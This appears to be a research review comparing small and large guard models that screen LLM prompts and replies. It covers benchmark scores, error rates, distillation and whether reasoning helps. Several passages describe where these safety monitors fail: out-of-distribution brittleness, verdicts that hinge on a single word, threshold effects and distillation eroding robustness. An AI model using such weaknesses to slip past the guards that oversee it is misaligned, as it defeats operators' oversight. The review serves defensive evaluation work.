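# Can small specialised safety models match billion-parameter ones, and what would that mean for the cost of LLM security?

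## What is a guard model, and what would count as matching a larger one?

A guard model reads the prompts users send to a language model, the replies that come back, or both, and judges whether they are harmful. Companies that build chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents on large language models often run a guard model as a separate component. The language model it screens is called the guarded model.

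The guard can work at two points. It can read the prompt before the guarded model runs, so that the service can refuse the request, or it can read the reply, normally together with the prompt, so that the service can withhold it. The two judgements often differ. If someone asks for help with a fraud and the chatbot declines, the prompt is harmful but the reply is not. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a guard can check that too. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected output from four such models and found that 57% of the prompts, 46% of the reasoning traces and 45% of the final replies were unsafe.

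A guard classifies a text as safe or unsafe, usually based on a score between 0 and 1, and many guards also output the category of harm. The operator chooses the score above which the service blocks a text. That choice matters a great deal in any comparison of two guards.

### How guards came to have billions of parameters

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Their count is the usual measure of a model's size and largely determines how much memory and computation the model needs. In this report, a "small" guard model has under 1 billion parameters, a "mid-sized" one has 1 billion to under 7 billion, and a "large" one has 7 billion or more.

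The first tools were small moderation systems that companies had built for online posts, such as Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and Azure AI Content Safety. *ProGuard* (2025) describes them as effective but proprietary. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Meta guard that set the pattern for later ones. The paper argued that the earlier tools fell short because they did not distinguish risks posed by the user from risks posed by the assistant, did not let operators change the policy or retrain the model, and used small models that were limited compared with larger language models.

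Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard by fine-tuning Llama 2, which means training it further on one narrow task. They used the smallest of its three sizes, with 7 billion parameters, partly to keep costs down. They trained it on about three quarters of the 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's in-house testers had labelled. Llama Guard's input contains a numbered list of forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories on a second line. The probability it assigns to that first word serves as the score. Because the list of categories is part of the input, an operator can use a different list without retraining the model.

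Llama Guard matched or beat the older tools on two public tests. But it also differed from them in training data and policy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its extra parameters.

Others copied the design. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 builds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, WildGuard on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, and Google's ShieldGemma family on Gemma 2, at sizes from 2 to 27 billion. Smaller guards followed. The 18 that Wu and colleagues tested start at 0.5 billion parameters, and *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presented one with 0.3 billion. The smallest now have around 0.1 billion, so the largest ShieldGemma is more than 200 times their size.

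### How a guard reaches a verdict

Llama Guard is a decoder, the type of model used in chatbots. A decoder generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it processes each token using only the context before it. Each token it generates takes one forward pass, which is one run of an input through the model. A guard that answers with a single "yes" or "no" therefore needs one pass, while a guard that writes out its reasoning first may need hundreds.

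An encoder reads the whole text at once, interpreting each word using all the others as context, and outputs a label after one forward pass through the network. GLiGuard, an encoder, takes as input the text to be judged and the candidate labels, each preceded by a marker. The model computes large sets of internal numbers, called activations, at every position in the input. A small classifier then converts the activations at each marker into a score for that label. One pass yields verdicts on the prompt and the reply, a judgement of whether the reply is a refusal, and scores for 14 categories of harm and 11 styles of jailbreak (a prompt written to make a model give an answer that its developer meant it to refuse).

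Probes and cascades also use little compute and are easy to confuse with small guard models. A probe is a very small classifier that developers train on another model's activations. Its own size is negligible, but it works only while the guarded model is running, and it relies on what that much larger model has computed. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) measures how a probe's errors depend on the guarded model's size. A cascade, or staged system, runs everything through a model that uses little compute and passes only suspicious or uncertain cases to one that uses more. The first model only has to pass on the right cases, which is a weaker requirement than matching the second. Good results for a probe or a cascade are therefore not evidence that a small guard model can work alone.

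Many small guards are trained by distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the judgements of a larger one (the teacher). In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 to label roughly 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets, then trained a range of much smaller students on those labels. Grading the students against the teacher's labels would reward them for copying its mistakes, so the researchers scored both on 6,361 separately labelled prompts. On adversarial text, the students matched the teacher in the sense that their confidence intervals overlapped, which is weaker than showing that they are equal. On ordinary, clean prompts, the teacher scored higher.

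### Counting the errors

In an invented test, two guards, A and B, each score 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful and 900 are harmless. The table sorts the prompts by each guard's score. The scores for the harmless prompts are distributed the same way for both guards.

| Score | Harmful prompts, guard A | Harmful prompts, guard B | Harmless prompts, either guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 or more | 50 | 10 | 9 |
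| 0.5 to under 0.9 | 30 | 70 | 36 |
| 0.1 to under 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 135 |
| under 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 720 |

Suppose the operator blocks everything that scores 0.5 or more. Either guard then flags 80 harmful prompts and 45 harmless ones.

- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the guard flags: 80/100 = 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags: 45/900 = 5%.
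- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 80/125 = 64%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.71.

AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless item. Counting ties within a row as half, guard A ranks 84,577.5 pairs correctly and guard B ranks 83,677.5, for AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.93.

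The two guards have the same F1 score and nearly the same AUROC. But suppose the operator will tolerate a false-positive rate of at most 1%, which requires raising the threshold to 0.9. At that threshold, Guard A still catches 50% of the harmful prompts, while Guard B catches 10%.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares a small encoder with a mid-sized guard that writes out its reasoning. Their average F1 scores were within about a point of each other, but at a 1% false-positive rate the encoder caught 44.8% of harmful items, while the reasoning guard caught 10.1%.

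F1 also depends on how much of the test is harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, guard A has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. On a test where 57% of prompts are unsafe, as in *TRACE*, its F1 would be 0.87. If only one prompt in a hundred were harmful, the same guard's F1 would fall to 0.24, because false alarms would outnumber correct detections by about six to one. F1 is therefore useful for comparing guards on the same test, but it is a poor predictor of what an operator will see in live traffic.

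### What "match" can mean

The claim that small guard models match large ones comes in a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, an operator could replace a large guard with a small one and the service would be equally well protected. In the weak form, the small guard gets equal scores on benchmarks (fixed public test sets) at lower cost. Papers mostly assert something close to the weak form. Zaratiana and colleagues call their guard "competitive", and Cruz Filho and colleagues expressly disclaim any superiority over their teacher. The step from there to equal protection is easy to take without noticing, since "match" covers at least four different results:

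1. Equal average F1 across a set of benchmarks. Researchers can measure this cheaply and report it most often. The average can hide large movements: when Zaratiana and colleagues let GLiGuard's harm categories override a "safe" verdict, F1 rose by 4.3 points on one test and fell by 4.0 on another, and the average moved by 0.7.
2. Equal recall at a strict false-positive rate, such as 1%. This is closer to what an operator needs, because a service with mostly harmless traffic cannot afford to block one honest user in twenty.
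3. Equal performance on unseen inputs, ones that are out-of-distribution: from a source, or of a kind, that was absent from the training data. *RADE* (2026) argues that a specialised model may do very well inside its distribution and be brittle just outside it, and that operators should therefore define where they trust it and keep a route to a broader model or a person.
4. Equal resistance to adaptive attackers, people who know or probe the defence and change the attack until it works. A fixed test set does not measure this, since its prompts stay the same whatever the guard does.

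Equal average F1 is enough for the weak form of matching. The strong form also requires the other three results, and a guard could achieve any one of them without the rest.

### Small chatbots are a separate question

Whether a small chatbot itself behaves safely is a separate question. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 language models and averaged the results over nine areas, including resistance to jailbreaks, privacy, hallucination, code security and needless refusals. Within model families, the overall score rose steeply up to about 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters, 73.4 at 4 billion and only about 3 points more at 27 billion. They conclude that above 4 billion parameters, how developers train a model to behave matters more than its size.

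This does not establish a minimum size for guard models. A chatbot has to compose answers that are useful, accurate and harmless, while a guard has to sort texts into a few categories. Much of the *aiXamine* score covers things a guard doesn't do, such as writing secure code and giving factually accurate answers. If the curve did apply to guards, it would count against small ones, since the 0.8-billion-parameter model is on the steep part, more than 14 points below the 4-billion-parameter model from the same family.

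Deniz and colleagues found that one method of distillation cut a chatbot's robustness to adversarially reworded inputs from 56.9 to 2.6 on the same base architecture. This is a warning for guards, because it shows that a distilled model can keep much of its apparent ability and still lose its robustness. Guards may not suffer the same collapse, since that method trained the student on a larger model's written-out reasoning, whereas a guard usually learns from labels.

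### Who argues for small guards, and who for size

Zaratiana and colleagues at the company Fastino Labs argue for small guards because moderation is classification, and generating text with billions of parameters is a wasteful way to classify. In their comparison, the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma trails much smaller guards, and they conclude that data quality, training strategy and specialisation matter more than scale. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) says that carefully filtered synthetic data lets a compact model match or surpass larger ones on safety benchmarks. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) reports that enlarging separate guards for each domain from 0.6 billion parameters to 4 or 8 billion improved them little on average.

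By contrast, *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that guards with 4 billion parameters or fewer struggle with ambiguous wording and adversarial paraphrase, while those with 10 billion or more handle context better. To cut costs, it uses quantisation, which stores each parameter at lower precision. The paper describes this as shrinking a 14-billion-parameter guard to 3.3 billion while keeping over 98% of its benchmark accuracy. But quantisation normally saves memory without removing parameters, so this is better evidence for compressing a large guard than for training a small one.

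ShieldGemma's poor showing is weak evidence about size. Google designed it to detect four kinds of harm, so it will probably score worse on a test with a broader list, whatever its size. It is fairer to compare guards of different sizes from the same developer. In Wu and colleagues' results, the larger of these usually scores higher, but the gap varies widely. On prompts, PolyGuard's F1 rises from 83.5 at 0.5 billion parameters to 91.2 at 8 billion. Llama Guard 3 gains almost 25 points between 1 and 8 billion, while YuFeng-XGuard barely improves, from 88.2 at 0.6 billion to 88.3 at 8 billion.

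Larger guards might even perform worse on unfamiliar prompts, though this is still conjecture. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which tested ten guards, suggests that smaller models may overfit less to their training data and so generalise better, or that larger ones may have more capacity to memorise benchmark-specific patterns. It advises operators to test guards on held-out adversarial prompts instead of trusting published scores.

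## How do small guard models score on the standard moderation tests?

The best guard models with around 0.3 billion parameters come within two points of the average F1 scores of models more than twenty times their size. Researchers mostly test guards on the same dozen or so public datasets of prompts and replies labelled safe or unsafe. The guards differ in many ways besides size, which makes it harder to tell from these scores how much size matters.

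### Several questions in one pass

GLiGuard, the encoder from Fastino Labs, has 0.3 billion parameters. (A separate project, GLiNER Guard, also calls its models GLiGuard.) The operator picks the questions, and the software writes them into the input ahead of the text. Zaratiana and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Each question becomes a block: a marker that opens it, the name of the task in ordinary words, and the possible answers, each with its own marker in front. The safety question has two answers. The harm question has 14 categories and a label for harmless text.
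2. The blocks follow one another, then come a separator and the text to judge.
3. The encoder reads the whole sequence at once, so the activations at the marker before "unsafe" already reflect the text, the task name and the competing answers.
4. A two-layer network, the same one for every question, turns the activations at each answer's marker into a single number.
5. If only one answer can be right, the model converts the numbers into probabilities that add up to 1 and picks the largest. If several can hold at once, as with categories of harm, it converts each number separately and reports every answer that reaches 0.5.
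6. Fixed rules combine the results. Any category of harm turns the verdict to unsafe, even if the safety question came out safe, and a reply that the model classes as a refusal counts as safe.

An operator can therefore leave out questions without retraining. To prepare the model for partial lists, the researchers shuffled the answers during training, dropped each answer with 15% probability, and dropped whole tasks with 5% probability. They leave tests on other sets of categories to future work, so it is unclear whether the model can handle categories that were not in its training data.

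GLiGuard averaged an F1 of 87.7 on five sets of prompts, while PolyGuard-Qwen, which has 7 billion parameters, had the highest average at 89.4. On four sets of replies, GLiGuard averaged 82.7, second to Qwen3Guard, which has 8 billion parameters and averaged 84.1. Zaratiana and colleagues evaluated a product their own company sells. They also chose the rule in step 6 after comparing several on the same tests, but that rule added only 0.7 points to the prompt average and nothing to the reply average compared with using the safety question alone.

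### What the averages hide

The reply average combines four very different results. GLiGuard beats Qwen3Guard by 14 points on SafeRLHF but scores 74.3 on XSTest, almost 18 points behind. The ranking therefore depends on which tests are included. GLiGuard trails by 1.4 points across all four, but would trail by 6.5 without SafeRLHF and lead by 4.1 without XSTest. Operators should probably look at XSTest first, since it includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

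The prompt average is also flawed, because two of its five tests barely separate the guards. Six of the seven guards score above 97 on SimpleSafetyTests, which has only 100 prompts, and five do on HarmBench's prompts. Averaging only the other three tests widens PolyGuard-Qwen's lead over GLiGuard from 1.7 points to 2.3 and moves Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter NemoGuard from fifth in the published ranking to first.

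### Training data or size?

Most comparisons between guards change both the training data and the model size. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, make it possible to separate their effects. Their guard is an encoder that classifies a prompt as safe or unsafe and marks the words behind that classification. To label those words for training, they asked GPT-4o-mini two loaded questions about each prompt, one assuming it was safe and the other assuming it was unsafe. They kept only the words that appeared in both answers, and only for prompts where GPT-4o-mini rejected the false assumption.

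The guard comes in three sizes, with 22, 86 and 304 million parameters, each trained separately on three datasets. Trained and tested on Aegis 2.0, the largest version scored 87.5, compared with 86.8 for the 8-billion-parameter AegisGuard. On WildGuardMix it scored 87.7, compared with 88.9 for the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, it scored 78.6. Another small guard, with 770 million parameters, had the top score on that test, 82.2.

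The explanations contribute little to these scores. A plain classifier on the same encoder, without explanations, scored 87.4 on Aegis 2.0 and 87.1 on WildGuardMix. The explanations seem to point at the right words. When Islam and Surdeanu hid the one word that the largest version had marked most confidently in each prompt, its F1 on Aegis 2.0 fell from 87.8 to 66.1. That is reassuring for a reviewer who wants to know why the guard blocked something, but it also means that many verdicts depend on a single word. GLiGuard's developers found that their encoder raises false alarms over words like "punish" in harmless sentences.

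WildGuardMix gives the cleanest estimate of how model size affects scores, because WildGuard, GLiGuard and the Arizona guard were all trained on it. On its test set, the plain classifier with 86 million parameters scores 87.2 and the one with 304 million scores 87.1. GLiGuard scores 87.5, and WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, scores 88.9. The roughly eightyfold increase from 86 million to 7 billion parameters therefore adds less than two points. Size matters more below 86 million, where the smallest version of Islam and Surdeanu's guard scores 83.3.

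On that same test set, their 304-million-parameter guard scores 87.7 after training on WildGuardMix, 79.0 after training on Aegis 2.0 and 67.5 after training on ToxicChat. The choice of training set changed the score by up to 20 points, whereas GLiGuard's averages are less than two points below those of its best large competitors.

Differences in the amount of training data are a serious problem for tables that compare guards from different developers. In the list that Wu and colleagues compiled, ShieldGemma was trained on 10,500 samples, WildGuard on 86,759, an Nvidia guard on 514,617 and YuFeng-XGuard on 2.8 million. The versions of YuFeng-XGuard with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters scored almost the same on prompts. Enough data may let a small guard catch up with a large one, though this evidence comes from only one developer's family of models.

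Training and testing a guard on different parts of the same dataset, such as WildGuardMix, adds a subtler bias because the guard has learned that dataset's conventions about where harm begins. Islam and Surdeanu checked that their training and test prompts have little wording in common, which is evidence against simple memorisation but doesn't rule out shared labelling habits.

### What a distilled guard loses

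Cruz Filho and colleagues held the data fixed in another way, by training all their small student models on labels from one teacher model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. They chose it after testing several candidates. It processed each prompt once, up to 512 tokens, and produced a verdict and hazard codes, which software mapped to seven categories of harm. Labelling took about eight hours on one modest graphics card.

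The researchers corrected two kinds of error in the teacher model's labels. The teacher often missed personal data, so they added the missing label to 1,711 synthetic prompts that were certain to contain some. It also marked some prompts as safe in two datasets that consist entirely of harmful requests. For those, they checked the output of the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 first, then the original dataset's label, and dropped the 90 prompts that neither resolved.

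The researchers scored each model by its average F1 over the seven categories, a harder test than telling safe from unsafe. On clean prompts, the teacher scored 0.556, DistilBERT (an encoder with 66 million parameters) scored 0.500, and a decoder with 0.5 billion parameters scored 0.503. A crude baseline that only counts words and word fragments scored 0.529, higher than every neural student, but it also flagged a quarter of the 600 harmless prompts in the test. The researchers had chosen many of those prompts because they look suspicious.

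If a prompt is blocked when it is flagged in any category, DistilBERT caught 77.1% of the harmful prompts and the teacher 73.6%, but DistilBERT also flagged 10.3% of the harmless ones, against the teacher's 4.8%. Every model used the same threshold of 0.5, so DistilBERT may have caught more harmful prompts only because it flags more readily. Comparing the two at an equal false-positive rate would settle this.

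The 0.5-billion-parameter decoder did better on false alarms, at 3.8%, while catching 70.8% of the harmful prompts. Its false-alarm rate was clearly lower than the 11.5% of the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, but not clearly lower than that of its teacher, the 8-billion-parameter version. The decoder raised 23 false alarms and the teacher 29, and the confidence intervals overlap (2.3% to 5.3% and 3.2% to 6.5%). Cruz Filho and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the decoder has a real advantage over both versions on false alarms.

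### When "small" means 3 billion

Other claims made for small guards concern models with well over 1 billion parameters. The French company Mistral released Shieldstral in August 2026 as a 3-billion-parameter model, though Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) lists it at 3.8 billion. The operator writes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and the model compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after one forward pass. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues trained it on about 54 million examples (*Shieldstral*, 2026). Many pair the same text with different questions, so the model has to learn which rule a text breaks.

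Shieldstral averaged an F1 of 84.9 on text, tying with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 20 billion parameters and is about seven times Shieldstral's size. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) nevertheless says in its summary that the model "outperforms models up to 7x its size". On a test of unfamiliar policies, Shieldstral scored 91.3 and OpenAI's guard scored 94.1. Every rival in the comparison has at least 4 billion parameters, so the results don't show how a guard under 1 billion would do.

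The developers also built the test of unfamiliar policies, using language models to write pairs of closely related texts, only one of which breaks a given rule. They used different categories and language models from those behind the training data, but Shieldstral had still been trained on pairs of this kind, and its rivals probably hadn't. On a validation set, adding the generated pairs to the training data raised F1 from 61.1 to 84.4 at the same model size. Part of that gain seems to come from the model flagging text more readily, since recall rose from 46% to 95% while precision fell from 91% to 76%.

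The table pairs each small guard model with a large model from the same comparison. Scores can be compared only within a row, because the tests and scoring differ between rows.

| Guard | Parameters | Task | F1 | Large rival | Rival's F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | Prompts, five tests | 87.7 | PolyGuard-Qwen, 7 billion | 89.4 |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | Replies, four tests | 82.7 | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 84.1 |
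| Lightweight Explainable Guardrail | 0.3 billion | Prompts, Aegis 2.0 | 87.5 | AegisGuard, 8 billion | 86.8 |
| Lightweight Explainable Guardrail | 0.3 billion | Prompts, WildGuardMix | 87.7 | WildGuard, 7 billion | 88.9 |
| Distilled DistilBERT | 0.07 billion | Seven categories, clean prompts | 50.0 | Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 55.6 |
| Distilled DistilBERT | 0.07 billion | Seven categories, adversarial prompts | 61.8 | Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 58.8 |
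| Shieldstral | 3 billion | Prompts and replies | 84.9 | gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 84.9 |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | Unfamiliar policies | 91.3 | gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 94.1 |

Even the parameter counts are not fully comparable. GLiGuard and the 86-million-parameter version of the Lightweight Explainable Guardrail start from the same published encoder, DeBERTa-v3-base, but GLiGuard's developers report 0.3 billion parameters for their finished model. The lower figure appears to leave out the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers.

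### Whose definition of harm?

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares 14 open guards on 79,331 samples from four datasets. A Qwen guard with 4 billion parameters had the highest recall, catching 83.97% of the unsafe content. Larger guards, including Llama Guard with 12 billion parameters and gpt-oss-safeguard with 20 billion, missed up to 75% of the unsafe content. The paper concludes that size does not correlate with detection, and its results look like strong evidence for that.

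But the ranking is based on recall, and a guard that flagged every text would have a recall of 100%. Calvi and colleagues justify the choice by arguing that a missed harm is worse than a false alarm. That may be right for a single text, but a service with mostly harmless traffic has far more opportunities for false alarms than for missed harms. The Qwen guards also have a third verdict, "controversial", between safe and unsafe, and counting it as unsafe gives the same model a higher recall. Calvi and colleagues averaged the results of counting it as safe and as unsafe, which is reasonable, but an operator would use one or the other.

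The definition of harm matters at least as much. The workshop benchmark counts profanity as unsafe, so a guard whose policy permits swearing is marked wrong for following that policy. HarmBench is one of the benchmark's four datasets, and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 scored 97.2 on its prompts in GLiGuard's comparison. The model's misses in the workshop benchmark therefore probably came mostly from the other three datasets.

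Small guards also score poorly when a test's definition of unsafe input differs from the one they were built for. Islam and Surdeanu report an F1 of 8.5 on Aegis 2.0 for Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which has 86 million parameters, and present this as weak performance by an industry model similar in size to theirs. But Meta built Prompt Guard to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), so one would expect it to score low on ordinary harmful requests.

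*AprielGuard* (2025) calls detailed comparison by category unreliable because guards and datasets define their categories in incompatible ways, so it scores only a yes-or-no judgement of harm. Those scores are easier to compute, but the threshold for harm still differs between guards. Cruz Filho and colleagues declined to compare their student models with ShieldGemma or IBM's Granite Guardian because any mapping between the categories would itself have introduced differences.

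Some of the test labels are doubtful under any definition of "unsafe". Zaratiana and colleagues checked a sample of GLiGuard's errors and found a request for a hit man labelled safe. They also found the fragment "Yes, that is the one" labelled unsafe, apparently because the labeller had seen the rest of the conversation. They infer that GLiGuard's real error rates are lower than its scores suggest. This is plausible, but bad labels also lower the scores of rival models, and nobody checked those models' errors in the same way. The leading guards are only one or two points apart, so labelling errors might be enough to change their ranking.

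The studies may not all calculate F1 the same way. Zaratiana and colleagues describe their scores as macro-averaged F1, which normally averages over the safe and unsafe classes, while Islam and Surdeanu use F1 on the unsafe class. Yet both report 88.9 for WildGuard on its own test. Two different measures would be unlikely to agree so closely, so both studies may have used the same measure and described it differently. Islam and Surdeanu also copied several competing models' scores from the paper that introduced Aegis 2.0, which may have used different settings from theirs.

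Shieldstral has had one independent test. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested Shieldstral and Llama Guard 4 on posts from the social network Bluesky, using Bluesky's own policy as the standard. The specialised guards did no better than general-purpose models that read text and images. The guards designed to adapt to a policy had high recall but flagged too many harmless posts. Social-media posts are very different from chatbot prompts, so these results don't overturn Mistral's scores, but they do bear on its claim that operators can re-target the model just by writing a new policy.

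### Is there a best size for security?

Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026) claim in *Condensing Law of Security Information* that security tasks have an ideal model size, beyond which larger models do worse. On their account, an attack appears as an anomaly in otherwise normal input, and a small model hasn't learned enough about normal input to use that anomaly. A large model has learned so much that it corrects the anomaly, much as a reader skips over a typo, before its later layers can use the signal.

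Usable information can be modelled as U = K × R, where K is how much the model has learned about normal data and R is the share of security-relevant information that survives in its activations. If K rises with model size while R falls, U can peak at an intermediate size.

Two of their theorems are supposed to show that R falls. With ε for the model's error rate when it restores the normal content, and A, B, C and D for constants (A and C are positive), these are:

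- 1 − ε ≤ B + A·K
- R ≤ C·ε + D

According to the first inequality, good restoration requires knowledge, but a model with a lot of knowledge (a large K) could still leave the anomaly alone. So the theorems allow R to fall as models grow, but don't require it to. The second inequality also assumes that the later layers see only the restored input, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Tan and colleagues acknowledge part of this by calling the law a conjecture and the product K × R an ansatz, meaning a form they assumed rather than derived.

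The first experiment used Pythia, a family of models that differ in size but share the same training data. At the eighth and twelfth blocks of layers, the average activations for normal and malicious web requests moved closer together as the models grew. But the eighth block is near the end of a shallow model and near the start of a deep one, so relative depth might explain the trend. The experiment also concerns what a probe could read from a model's activations, not how well a stand-alone guard would perform.

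In the second experiment, Tan and colleagues scored twelve existing models on 1,000 items drawn equally from code, network traffic, system logs and records of AI agents' actions. Scores peaked at an intermediate size, but twelve models are few for fitting a curve, and they presumably differ in training as well as size. One model, StarCore, had been fine-tuned on a special data format and beat the others despite being smaller, so they fitted it separately. Its result again suggests that training data matters more than size.

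None of the 1,000 items comes from a moderation test. The proposed mechanism also fits moderation poorly, because a plainly worded request for help committing fraud, for example, contains no anomaly for a large model to correct.

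## Does a guard model need to reason before it decides?

A guard model probably doesn't need to reason first to do well on the standard moderation tests. In the most tightly controlled comparison so far, a guard that was trained to write out its reasoning scored no higher than one that was trained to give only the verdict. The answer is less clear for images, rules the guard has never seen, and requests that only imply harm.

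This matters for small guards because the small encoders that come closest to large guards can't write out any reasoning.

### The case for reasoning

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) list three weaknesses of guards that output only labels: training on labels alone limits their performance, they give no explanation, and they struggle with new kinds of harm because they depend on fixed categories. The paper argues that a guard that reasons step by step should do better on all three. *RSafe* (2025) also predicts that reasoning will help with adversarial prompts and emerging kinds of harm.

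GuardReasoner's training had two stages. Liu and colleagues first gave GPT-4o about 127,000 examples with their correct labels and had it write the reasoning that led to each label. They then trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to produce that reasoning, followed by the verdict. In the second stage, they sampled several outputs for each example and kept only the examples that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They trained the model to prefer the correct outputs, giving more weight to examples it usually got wrong.

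The three sizes averaged F1 scores of 81.75, 82.50 and 84.09 over three tasks: spotting harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals. WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 81.96.

To check whether reasoning was responsible, Liu and colleagues trained the same base models on the same source datasets without the reasoning text. At 1 billion parameters, the model without reasoning scored 74.71, and the one with reasoning scored 81.01 after the first stage. At 8 billion, the scores were 67.48 without reasoning and 83.34 with it.

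Those baselines look too weak. The 8-billion-parameter model without reasoning scored 7 points below the 1-billion-parameter one, and 11 points below the same 8-billion-parameter model trained on WildGuard's data alone. Most of the 11-point gap came from refusals, where F1 fell from 87.65 to 56.57 once the researchers mixed in the other datasets. Something seems to have gone wrong with the mixed training. If so, much of the apparent gain from reasoning is due to a faulty baseline.

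The evidence on explanations is also weak. Three annotators relabelled cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with the official label, after reading its verdict and explanation. With the new labels, the largest version's average score rose from 84.09 to 90.98, while Llama Guard 3 gained just 0.9 points on prompts. The new labels were likely to favour GuardReasoner because the annotators had read its explanations and reviewed only the cases counted as its errors. Liu and colleagues concede that this relabelling is a "crude proxy" for explainability.

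For new kinds of harm, they give an example but no measurement. *ReasoningShield* (2025) measures a related ability by testing GuardReasoner on other models' reasoning traces, a kind of text its training data did not cover. GuardReasoner averaged 78.7 at 1 billion parameters and 80.6 at 8 billion, while a 1-billion-parameter guard trained on such traces averaged 87.5. In this test, relevant training data helped more than size or GuardReasoner's style of reasoning.

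### The same model, with and without reasoning

Na ran the comparison that GuardReasoner's baselines should have provided. The corpus was GuardReasoner's own, 127,465 conversations in Na's count. Each comes with a written chain of reasoning and three labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The experiment went as follows:

1. Na took one base model, a Llama 3.2 decoder with 1.24 billion parameters, and trained one version to write the reasoning and then the verdicts.
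2. Na trained a second version to write only the verdicts. The data, the optimiser and the schedule of one pass through the corpus stayed the same.
3. Na repeated each training run with three random seeds, to see how much the scores vary by chance.
4. Na scored both versions on the 13 public tests that Liu and colleagues had used, averaging first within each of the three tasks and then across them.

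The two versions performed about equally well, scoring 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 between seeds.

Na also trained LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters, on the labels alone, and it scored 82.90. The table compares these results with those of the released versions of GuardReasoner.

| Model | Parameters | Writes reasoning? | Average F1 |
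| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5, trained by Na | 0.22 billion | Yes | 72.97 |
| T5, trained by Na | 0.22 billion | No | 80.02 |
| Llama 3.2, trained by Na | 1.24 billion | Yes | 81.35 |
| Llama 3.2, trained by Na | 1.24 billion | No | 81.42 |
| LeanGuard | 0.395 billion | No | 82.90 |
| GuardReasoner, scored by Na | 1 billion | Yes | 82.05 |
| GuardReasoner, scored by Liu and colleagues | 3 billion | Yes | 82.50 |
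| GuardReasoner, scored by Liu and colleagues | 8 billion | Yes | 84.09 |

T5, an older design that pairs an encoder with a decoder, dropped 7 points. Na doesn't treat this drop as strong evidence, and it may come from a known weakness of text generation. In training, the model always continues from correct reasoning, but in use it has to continue from its own reasoning, including any mistakes.

The table supports a narrower claim than Na's paper makes. Na concludes that reasoning brings no measurable gain on a fixed base model at either 1.24 or 3 billion parameters. But Na never trained a 3-billion-parameter model without reasoning, so the result at that size only compares GuardReasoner with a different kind of model. Na also leaves out the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which scores 1.2 points higher than LeanGuard. That lead could come from reasoning, model size or the second stage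 of training.

LeanGuard's lead over the smaller reasoning guards doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either. LeanGuard's underlying encoder is newer than the Llama decoder and reads text in both directions, and Na acknowledges that either difference might help. LeanGuard does show that a small guard without reasoning can match a mid-sized guard with it.

*RealGuard* (2026) provides some outside support. It tested several guards that write no reasoning on the same five sets of replies that Liu and colleagues used. The smallest Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 79.21 when its "controversial" verdicts counted as unsafe, compared with the 79.06 that Liu and colleagues report for the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner. The comparison is probably fair, because the two studies' scores for WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 agree to within about 0.1 points.

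### Does the verdict come before the reasoning?

If reasoning doesn't change the score, the guard may have chosen a verdict before writing any reasoning. Na's argument for this starts from the fact that the guard generates its reasoning from the input, so the reasoning can't contain any information about the right verdict that the input lacks. Reasoning could still make the verdict easier to work out, as writing out the steps does in long division.

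Suppose a guard model's verdict after reasoning differs from the one it would have given at first glance in at most a fraction ε of cases. Reasoning can then correct a wrong first verdict in at most that fraction of cases. If ε is small, the reasoning is almost entirely justification after the fact.

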